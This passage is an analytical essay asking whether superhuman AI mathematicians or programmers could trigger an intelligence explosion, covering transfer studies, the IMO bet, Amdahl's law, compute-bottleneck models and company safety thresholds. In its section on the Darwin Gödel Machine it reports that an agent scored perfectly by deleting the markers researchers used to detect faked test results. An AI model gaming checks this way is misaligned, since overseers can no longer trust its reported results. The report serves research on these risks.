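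Experiments on a wider range of subjects also suggest that training in one field has limited benefits in others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with the versions their developers had started from. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the developers trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points elsewhere. Training in mathematics improved coding, and training in coding improved mathematics, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise describes the gains outside mathematics as limited.

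*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result. It gives statistical bounds on how well a model trained in one of four fields will do in another. Mathematics was the best field to train on, improving the bound for general reasoning by 25.9 points. It was also the hardest to improve by training on the other fields.

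These experiments used fairly small models that were far from superhuman at mathematics, so they can't show what happens once a model is superhuman. Hilton expects transfer to weaken at that stage because progress will depend more on the specialised intuitions of particular areas. That seems plausible, since the habit of checking each step is more useful to a lawyer than knowing which estimate to try on the zeta function.

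### What general models can do

People who expect more transfer can point to the systems that now do the best mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. As Willison recounts, people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini worked in ordinary language and reached gold-medal standard within the students' time limit.

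General models have caught up in formal proof as well. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a simple program that let Claude Opus 4.5 write a proof in Lean and revise it up to 50 times. Claude had no special training, but it easily beat provers that don't revise their work and scored about as well as far more complicated systems. Specialised provers, by contrast, tend to do worse on unfamiliar areas of mathematics, according to *LAMP* (2026).

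This shows that a system with broad abilities can become excellent at mathematics, but not that any system excellent at mathematics must have broad abilities. Gemini also had some specialised help. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, its developers trained it on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions.

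### A bet on the Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known writers on AI risk, had already used the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) to test a broader disagreement. Yudkowsky expected AI to advance suddenly, while Christiano expected more gradual progress. They debated this in late 2021 and looked for an event on which their predictions differed. At the IMO, the world's best school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold under those conditions by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

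Both men thought gold was unlikely, and they agreed to treat Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Because he had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, a gold medal would earn him one bit of credit. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then move from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold medal, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, since the two had given that outcome similar probabilities, 92% and 84%.

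Christiano also wrote down how gold would change his views. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He would take gold as some support for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. But he didn't think it would reveal much about the nature of intelligence, partly because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It also wouldn't show whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving.

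Yudkowsky stressed that they settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several events that he thought fit Christiano's picture of the future better than his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Those events were more relevant to their main disagreement but much harder to bet on.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI hadn't officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and three former medallists graded its proofs. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher than the AI systems, five of them with perfect scores, Scientific American reports.

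Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment on the post. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule, so that part of his forecast was correct in 2025.

One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, had foreseen how this could happen. He thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 Olympiad's problems while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth. A gold medal depends partly on which problems the organisers choose.

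Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using difficulty ratings from a respected Olympiad coach. The systems solved the five problems rated 5 to 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range that might have shown whether the systems had gained a new ability.

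Each system had a single submission, and Epoch AI found no logical gaps in the five solutions. The proofs were in ordinary language, which a computer can't check automatically, so the result is some evidence that AI can become reliable in fields where experts recognise good work but have no mechanical test for it. That counts a little against Hilton's expectation of a long lag.

The bet settled very little about whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. If anything, a silver-medal standard in 2024 followed by a narrow gold in 2025 looks gradual, even though Christiano lost. After the result, one commenter on the post had lost track of which views of AI had led to the disagreement.

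### Do critics just move the goalposts?

People have made similar mistakes about what earlier milestones would show. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might rather talk about poetry than play chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which couldn't hold a conversation, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

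| Milestone | Year | Systems | What else they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 | Deep Blue | Nothing |
| Beating a leading Go professional | 2016 | AlphaGo | Nothing |
| Silver standard at the IMO | 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Other formal mathematics |
| Gold standard at the IMO | 2025 | Gemini and an OpenAI language model | Many tasks that involve text |

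AI researchers often complain that critics call a task proof of intelligence until a machine does it, and then say that it never needed intelligence. The critics can reply that each task turned out to be separable, meaning that a machine could do it without the other abilities that usually go with it in people. The critics have the better argument about chess. Nobody knew for certain that chess was separable until somebody built a machine that played it brilliantly and did nothing else, so it was reasonable for critics to change their minds then.

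The complaint is fairer against someone who treats a failure as evidence that machines lack some ability, but doesn't treat a later success as evidence that they have it. In 2022, Pinker supported his view that GPT-3 lacked human language competence by noting that no one used such systems to answer email or write legal briefs. People now use language models for both. Anyone persuaded by that argument should now be less confident in its conclusion.

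It is harder to accuse Pinker of shifting his position as a whole. He wrote in advance that larger models wouldn't be approaching general intelligence just because they stopped making silly mistakes. He also thinks scientists should keep devising new tests instead of relying on one benchmark to settle a question for good. This is consistent, but he had ruled out one kind of success as evidence against him before it happened.

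*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* suggested that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, it would have nothing else fundamental left to learn. The experiments on transfer give little support to this claim, at least for fields such as law and medicine. A commenter also objected that winning the Olympiad isn't the same as beating humans at mathematics, because research requires quite different abilities. That distinction matters less now that AI has produced research-level proofs.

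The argument that tasks are separable also becomes less reassuring as the same system masters more of them. Unlike Deep Blue, the later systems that solved Olympiad problems could also write code and answer questions about science. Aaronson says we can call our devices "mere tools" only because we can still do so many things that they can't. A system that outdid the best people in every important field would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, even if its abilities were all separate and *g* had no meaning for machines.

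## Would a superhuman mathematician or programmer be able to improve AI?

To set off an intelligence explosion, a machine would have to be good at making better AI, and each new AI would have to be better at this than the one that made it. The machine would not have to outdo people in every field. A superhuman programmer would probably speed up AI research, and a superhuman mathematician might, but it is much less clear that each improvement would keep leading to further ones.

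### A capacity that amplifies itself

Good expected a machine better than people at every intellectual activity to design better machines, which would design still better ones and soon leave human intelligence far behind. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage in full, in which Good calls the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

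A series of machines, each designing a better one, wouldn't improve without limit if the improvements shrank quickly enough. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5% and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

Good's argument assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this assumption in 2010, and Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* quotes it as the "proportionality thesis". If every machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor is more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine.

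Chalmers also saw that the argument doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity, and Pinker doubts that it is one. Any capacity will do if more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with still more of it. The capacity must also correlate with the abilities people care about, or trivial cases would qualify. For example, it is easy to write a program that writes a slightly longer program, which writes a longer one still, but this produces nothing useful.

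It is doubtful that superhuman skill at theorem proving would carry over broadly to other fields or to building better AI. In the experiments on transfer, training on mathematics helped with coding but not reliably with law, finance or medicine. The best number theorists are not usually the people who build the best AI, and there is no obvious reason why a machine that proves harder theorems should be proportionately better at building theorem provers.

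Thorstad makes a similar point about Chalmers's main example. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a fairly small difference in design capacity determined whether the result was a computer or nothing important. Thorstad objects that this switches from intelligence to skill in design. In his view, many people in Turing's day were cleverer than Turing but far worse at designing intelligent machines. He also points out that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when discoveries were easy, is weak evidence that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

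Coding is a better candidate, because AI systems run on code. But a language model's abilities depend mostly on its parameters, which a program adjusts during training and nobody writes by hand. A superhuman programmer could write that program faster and with fewer mistakes, but the resulting model's abilities also depend on the data, the computing power and the choice of what to try.

### Do the improvements pay for themselves?

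The central quantity is what Yudkowsky calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is how much extra intelligence a system gets back, and can invest again, when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons, and physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons per old one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, but if k is above 1 it grows until something stops it.

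He sets out three scenarios for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each equal step in performance takes exponentially more work than the last, so a machine that invests its intelligence in itself soon gets almost nothing back.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI gradually raises the rate of growth, and people have some time to react.
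- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is quick. Yudkowsky's argument for this one is that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves faster brains, whereas an AI could use its gains in just that way.

The length of each round matters as much as k. In Chicago k was only 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Yudkowsky says it would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k and no delay. AI research also has delays, since a large training run can take three months or more.

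Thorstad expects the returns to research to fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put in far more labour and money, and the productivity of its research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem as humans, because it comes from the subject rather than the researcher.

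He also warns against assuming that a curve will stay steep just because it has been steep so far. In one well-known model from 1960, the world's population becomes infinite by 2026.

Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power is less convincing. He cites research which found that exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But every extra 400 points on the chess scale multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. He also invited people who expect an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a fair answer, despite its faults.

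Diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress would slow, because the number of AI researchers would grow too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this balance with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times the AI workforce doubles when total research to date doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

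These figures are uncertain, and they describe what would happen after AI took over all AI research. The 22 co-authors, who include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, note that AI could be superhuman in a narrow field such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. The value of r does not measure how much that narrow skill would help.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, a design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, would improve itself by proving theorems. It could rewrite any part of itself, but would do so only after proving that the rewrite would help.

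The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its code, the available information about its surroundings and the goal used to measure its success. While the first program works on the task, the second looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now will achieve more of the goal than continuing the search. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program can include a new proof searcher, so the machine can also improve how it improves itself.

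For a Gödel machine, then, skill at proving theorems would be close to the capacity Chalmers had in mind. Better proof search finds useful rewrites sooner, and some of those rewrites improve the search itself. But the machine might never find its first proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some rewrites could be helpful even though the machine can't prove that they are.

Developers don't improve modern AI by proving that each change makes it better. The main obstacle to such proofs is defining "better" in formal logic, rather than a shortage of good theorem provers. Nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer, or axioms that describe what people will ask a language model.

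The narrower claim that a change to the training program will raise a model's score on 500 particular questions is a precise statement about a calculation. But without a theory that predicts what training does, the only sure way to prove it is to follow billions of parameters through every step, and it would be simpler to train the model and check its score.

Proof is still useful for changes that aren't supposed to affect the results. If a programmer finds a faster way to carry out a calculation, a proof can guarantee that the new code gives the same results as the old. Faster code makes AI cheaper to run, so AI can do more research on the same budget, but researchers still have to work out how to make a cleverer model.

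### Testing instead of proving

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving system that doesn't rely on proofs. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness that lets the model read and edit files and run commands. In each round the system picks an agent from its collection, and that agent rewrites part of its own harness. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works, it joins the collection, so later rounds can build on an agent that wasn't the best at the time.

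After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and had started to produce several solutions and choose between them.

In another version of the experiment, the original agent wrote all the changes and never benefited from them. That version improved less, which is direct evidence that coding skill can amplify itself, at least for a while.

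The system improved only the software around a fixed language model, though, and there is presumably a limit to how much good software can get out of one. Tests are also easier to cheat than proofs. When the researchers tried to stop agents from making up test results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect this.

To improve the model itself in the same way, a system would have to train a new model for each idea it tested, which takes much more compute than trying a new harness on some programming problems.

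### How much of AI research is code or proof?

Improving an AI model requires ideas for what to change, code to implement them, computing power for experiments, and people with the judgement to choose the experiments and interpret the results. *When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of the AI 2027 scenario, describes ideas as plentiful. Nobody can tell in advance which ones will work, so researchers train a model with each change and see whether it improves. Some people are much better than others at picking changes that work, a skill researchers call taste.

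Amdahl's law shows how much it helps to speed up just one of these parts. The computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967, to explain why adding processors to a computer does little for a program that can use them only part of the time. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become.

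Suppose proof-like work takes up 10% of the time spent on AI research. Nobody seems to have measured the true figure, but 10% may be too high. A machine that did this work instantly would cut a 100-day project to 90 days, making it about 1.11 times as fast. If coding takes up 50% of the time, doing it instantly would make the project twice as fast.

Past a certain point, it hardly matters how superhuman the machine is. If coding takes up half the time, a machine that codes 30 times as fast as people makes the whole project 1.94 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one makes it 2 times as fast. The breadth of the machine's skills matters much more. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, but the whole process can still become at most ten times as fast.

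Even a speed-up limited to tenfold would fit ten years of progress into one if it lasted, though it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

*AI 2027* predicted that its superhuman coder would make AI progress about five times as fast. By a simple application of Amdahl's law, a coder 30 times as fast as people would have to take over about 83% of the work to achieve this. *When Decades Become Days* argues that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and that even automating 80% of an engineer's work wouldn't be nearly enough, because progress also depends on computing power and data.

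The same analysis describes how AI might reach the 2,500-fold speed-up at the end of the scenario. The AI could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Together, these multiply to 2,500. Good programming is enough to avoid the bugs, which gives a factor of two, and it might help reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but most of the rest comes from judgement.

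There is a little evidence on how much coding skill helps with AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes experiments from early 2026 in which AI agents worked on large software projects and one AI research problem. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on the software, but made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on the research problem. There, they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

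Solutions to this research problem were also easy to check, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the gap. But it was only one problem, other people had already made most of the easy improvements, and the author hasn't revealed what it was. Newer models might also do better.

### Does the mix of work stay the same?

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same after a speed-up. That is right for a computer program, but researchers would change what they do if writing code took almost no effort. They could try complicated designs that had been too much trouble to build. They could also use abundant AI labour to make up for poor judgement. The author at Redwood Research did this on some smaller projects by having agents work far more thoroughly than a person with good judgement would need to.

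Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large number of tasks, some of which AI can do. People concentrate on the rest. The model includes a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, research output can rise to

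(1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

times what the same people could produce alone. When σ is zero, no task can stand in for any other, and the limit is the one that Amdahl's law gives. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, which makes the limits much higher.

| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Limit under Amdahl's law | Limit when σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
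| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |

So Amdahl's law could badly understate how much a superhuman programmer would help AI research. This matters much less for a superhuman mathematician, because even the more generous limit is small when the mathematician can do only 10% of the tasks.

However, a higher limit wouldn't be enough to cause an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates by itself only if AI keeps getting more efficient and keeps taking over more of the tasks. If its share of the tasks stops growing, the remaining human work holds progress back, ideas keep getting harder to find, and growth slows. A machine that became infinitely good at proving theorems but learned to do nothing else would therefore give research a single boost. There would also be no explosion if AI took over more and more tasks without becoming more efficient, because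 a fixed amount of computing power would have to cover all of them.

Tadepalli estimates both rates from recent progress. A value above 1 means the rate is fast enough for an explosion. The estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and relies on METR's time horizons. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happens in 49% of simulations that allow for this uncertainty.

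That leaves the answer almost completely uncertain. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more useful result. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle.

### What if computing power is the bottleneck?

Economists often describe production with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

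Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight given to computing power. The number ρ sets how well labour can replace computing power. The corresponding elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit and computing power stays fixed. With equal weights and one unit of each input at the start, the pace of progress approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) times the starting pace.

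| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

The answer depends almost entirely on ρ. Economic studies of other industries put it between about −1.2 and −0.15, and a well-known estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of six at most.

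Forethought expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. One reason is that the economic studies measure what happens when a firm has more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Another is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Forethought also finds a ceiling below ten implausible, because a huge workforce could do so much to design better experiments and stop bad ones early. The first two reasons seem sound, but the third rests on a guess about the question in dispute.

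A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the largest models show what will work in them. As the models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power, which cancels the savings. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest models grew faster than the supply of computing power, which reduced the number of these experiments the world could run.

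Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI companies. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used these to see how the companies changed their mix of computing power and staff as the price of computing fell relative to wages.

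With computing power as the input, the estimated elasticity was 2.58. As computing became far cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research spending. This is what one would expect if computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, in which case there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results conflict because the price of a unit of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for experiments as they got more expensive, which suggests that researchers can't replace them. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company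 can also run more experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI split its spending in 2024. It put spending on research computing at a third of spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this assumption could make their result for experiments badly wrong.

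Even the optimistic estimates may overstate how much a superhuman mathematician or programmer could improve AI. In these formulas, labour means all the mental work researchers do, including choosing what to try. A machine that only proves theorems or writes code does part of that work, so a lack of good judgement could limit progress before a lack of computing power did.

### The case for a large effect

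*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* sets aside the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. One commenter thought this might leave out the most important part. The commenter expected that AI that was cheap, fast and superhuman at every easily checked task would accelerate AI research substantially. It could do much of the coding and run some small experiments whose results might carry over to larger models, and there was a decent chance that its skills would extend well beyond that. The commenter guessed that automating all research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast, but noted that this automation would require some skills that are hard to check.

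Hilton agreed that AI's progress on easily checked software tasks would keep pace with its progress in mathematics, and left AI research for another discussion. About a year later he wrote that, if anything, he had underestimated how fast AI was improving at mathematics, which makes the commenter's question more pressing.

The details of AI research partly support the commenter. Redwood Research lists several kinds of work that are easy to check and don't need new ideas, such as writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact description, building internal tools, and testing different instructions for a model. But most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement, so the author would expect a moderate speed-up before something else limited progress.

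The author concedes that if AI could do these tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people, research would probably speed up enormously by some route that nobody uses today, perhaps through vast numbers of tiny experiments. That seems right, and it is an extreme case of the same objection to Amdahl's law. But such a machine would be far beyond what the thresholds for mathematics or programming require.

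Mathematics might also matter more than its present share of the work suggests. Another commenter on Hilton's post pointed out that nobody has a complete mathematical theory of why deep learning works. If a superhuman mathematician found one, researchers might be able to calculate which design would work best instead of training models to find out. They would then need far fewer experiments, and computing power might become less of a bottleneck. Nobody knows whether a theory with that much predictive power exists. It would have to account for the data as well as the network, and the hardest part might be finding the right concepts, which a theorem-proving threshold doesn't test.

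AlphaEvolve, an AI system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has already made AI training slightly faster. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores every version with an automatic test and builds on the best ones. Whitfill and Wu report that it found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. According to Google DeepMind, that model was Gemini itself, and the saving came from making one routine for multiplying matrices 23% faster.

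By Amdahl's law, that routine must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. On a three-month training run, the actual saving comes to slightly less than a day.

A 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and AlphaEvolve can look for savings in many routines at once. This is also a real example of the loop Good described, since the Gemini models helped make their successors cheaper to train. But if each generation took three months to train and found one more 1% saving, halving the training time would take about 17 years. For the loop to speed up, each new model would have to find bigger savings than the last, or find them sooner. Cheaper training makes the next model better at finding savings only if the company spends the money it saved on making that model more capable.

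## Can the pace of AI research be the threshold instead?

People who worry about an intelligence explosion care about mathematics and programming mainly because those skills might help AI improve itself. They could instead set the threshold by how much AI speeds up AI research. They would then not have to guess how well skill at proving theorems carries over to designing better models. But measuring the speedup requires knowing how fast the research would have gone without AI, which is hard to find out.

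### The progress multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, measures the effect with a "progress multiplier" for AI research and development (AI R&D), which is how many times faster AI software improves when researchers use AI than when they don't. With a multiplier of 2, six months of research yield as much progress as a year without AI. If the multiplier were 2 for three months and then 4 for three months, the half-year would yield 18 months' progress.

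The definition compares two versions of the leading AI project. One can use AI without restriction. The other can use AI only in a fixed role, such as writing training data or being the subject of an experiment. It can't use AI to choose experiments, carry them out or improve the training process. Neither version can expand its computing power by more than about 1%, so the multiplier measures only gains from better algorithms and data.

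That restriction matters because Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in computing power. If that half continued at its usual pace, a multiplier of 2 would make AI as a whole improve only 1.5 times as fast.

One clear advantage of the multiplier is that it captures speedups that a count of the tasks AI can do would mostly miss. Suppose an AI writes code no faster than people but picks experiments that are three times as informative. Researchers would spend as long as before on coding, yet progress would be about three times as fast.

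The multiplier works less well for discoveries that people would never have made by themselves, however long they worked, because it is then infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this. The same problem separates Bostrom's quality superintelligence from his speed superintelligence, since a ratio of speeds can't describe work that only one side can do.

### Milestones after coding

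The AI 2027 forecast expected a superhuman coder to have a multiplier of 5. It then set three more milestones on the way to superintelligence. When the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast in December 2025, it loosened some of the definitions and added a fourth milestone.

| Milestone | Definition in April 2025 | Definition in December 2025 | Multiplier forecast in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
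| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best human AI researcher's job 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers | Has research taste as good as a project whose researchers all match its best one, and can also replace its coders | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median, with the same extra speed and numbers | The same gap, without the extra speed and numbers | 250 |
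| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Not used | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professional by twice as much as the best exceeds the median, at every cognitive task | The same gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2,000 |

The technical meaning of "twice as much" also changed. In April 2025, it referred to ratios for AI researchers. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, a superintelligent AI researcher's work must be worth 16 times (four squared) the best researcher's.

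The December version measures how far someone is from the average in standard deviations. If the best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above the median, a level reached by about one person in 160, the AI must be 7.5 above it. In a normal distribution, about one person in 30 trillion would be that exceptional. AI Futures Project suggests imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths, which makes the definition exact, but an examiner would have no one to compare the AI with.

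The expert-dominating milestone is easier to picture. An AI reaches it if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

A superintelligence must do the same 95% of jobs, and must outperform the best human by the margin the "twice as much" rule requires. The median professional in this comparison is also imaginary. The definition uses the median of everyone who took the SAT, supposing they had all trained for the job, so that the standard doesn't depend on who enters each profession.

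The multipliers in the table are mostly guesswork, as Kokotajlo and Lifland say. They tried three methods for the superhuman AI researcher. Multiplying the gains from each way such an AI might help gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24. They found the agreement surprising, but both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. That factor came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

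These numbers strongly affect the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people without AI would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. A steady multiplier of 25 would shorten that to about nine months. They assumed the multiplier would climb to 250 along the way, which cuts the time to about three and a half months. Their 80% interval ran from two weeks to 56 years.

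In the December model, progress is less likely to keep accelerating. With Lifland's median settings, if better research taste were the only thing driving progress, each doubling of the multiplier would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies have written similar thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress would take one year.

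The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two indicators would be enough to show this. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generation of improvement, such as the step from the model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

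Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up refer to AI progress as a whole, so they are harder to reach than software multipliers of 2 and 5. If half of current progress comes from computing power, and computing power kept growing at its usual rate, reaching Anthropic's threshold would take a software multiplier of 3 and reaching OpenAI's lagging indicator would take a multiplier of 9. The superhuman coder in AI 2027, with its multiplier of 5, would then cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

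A threshold based on speed can also catch a substantial acceleration that comes before AI can do all of the research, which a threshold based on full automation would miss. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the section's conclusion. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of such an acceleration.

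### What the companies have measured

The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. Over the same period, AI took over a growing share of the work at AI companies, but it is much less clear how much their research sped up.

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of AI's share of AI research, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

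Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The index measures who does the work, so it is consistent with almost any research speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while the rest went at its old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising an agent takes time.

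Anthropic's other results vary widely depending on what they measure. On one task, Claude made a piece of training code run 52 times as fast. Staff were producing eight times as much code, although Anthropic said this overstated the gain in productivity. The Decoder reports that 130 employees, asked about their own productivity, gave a median estimate of a fourfold increase. Yet the company found no sustained doubling of AI progress.

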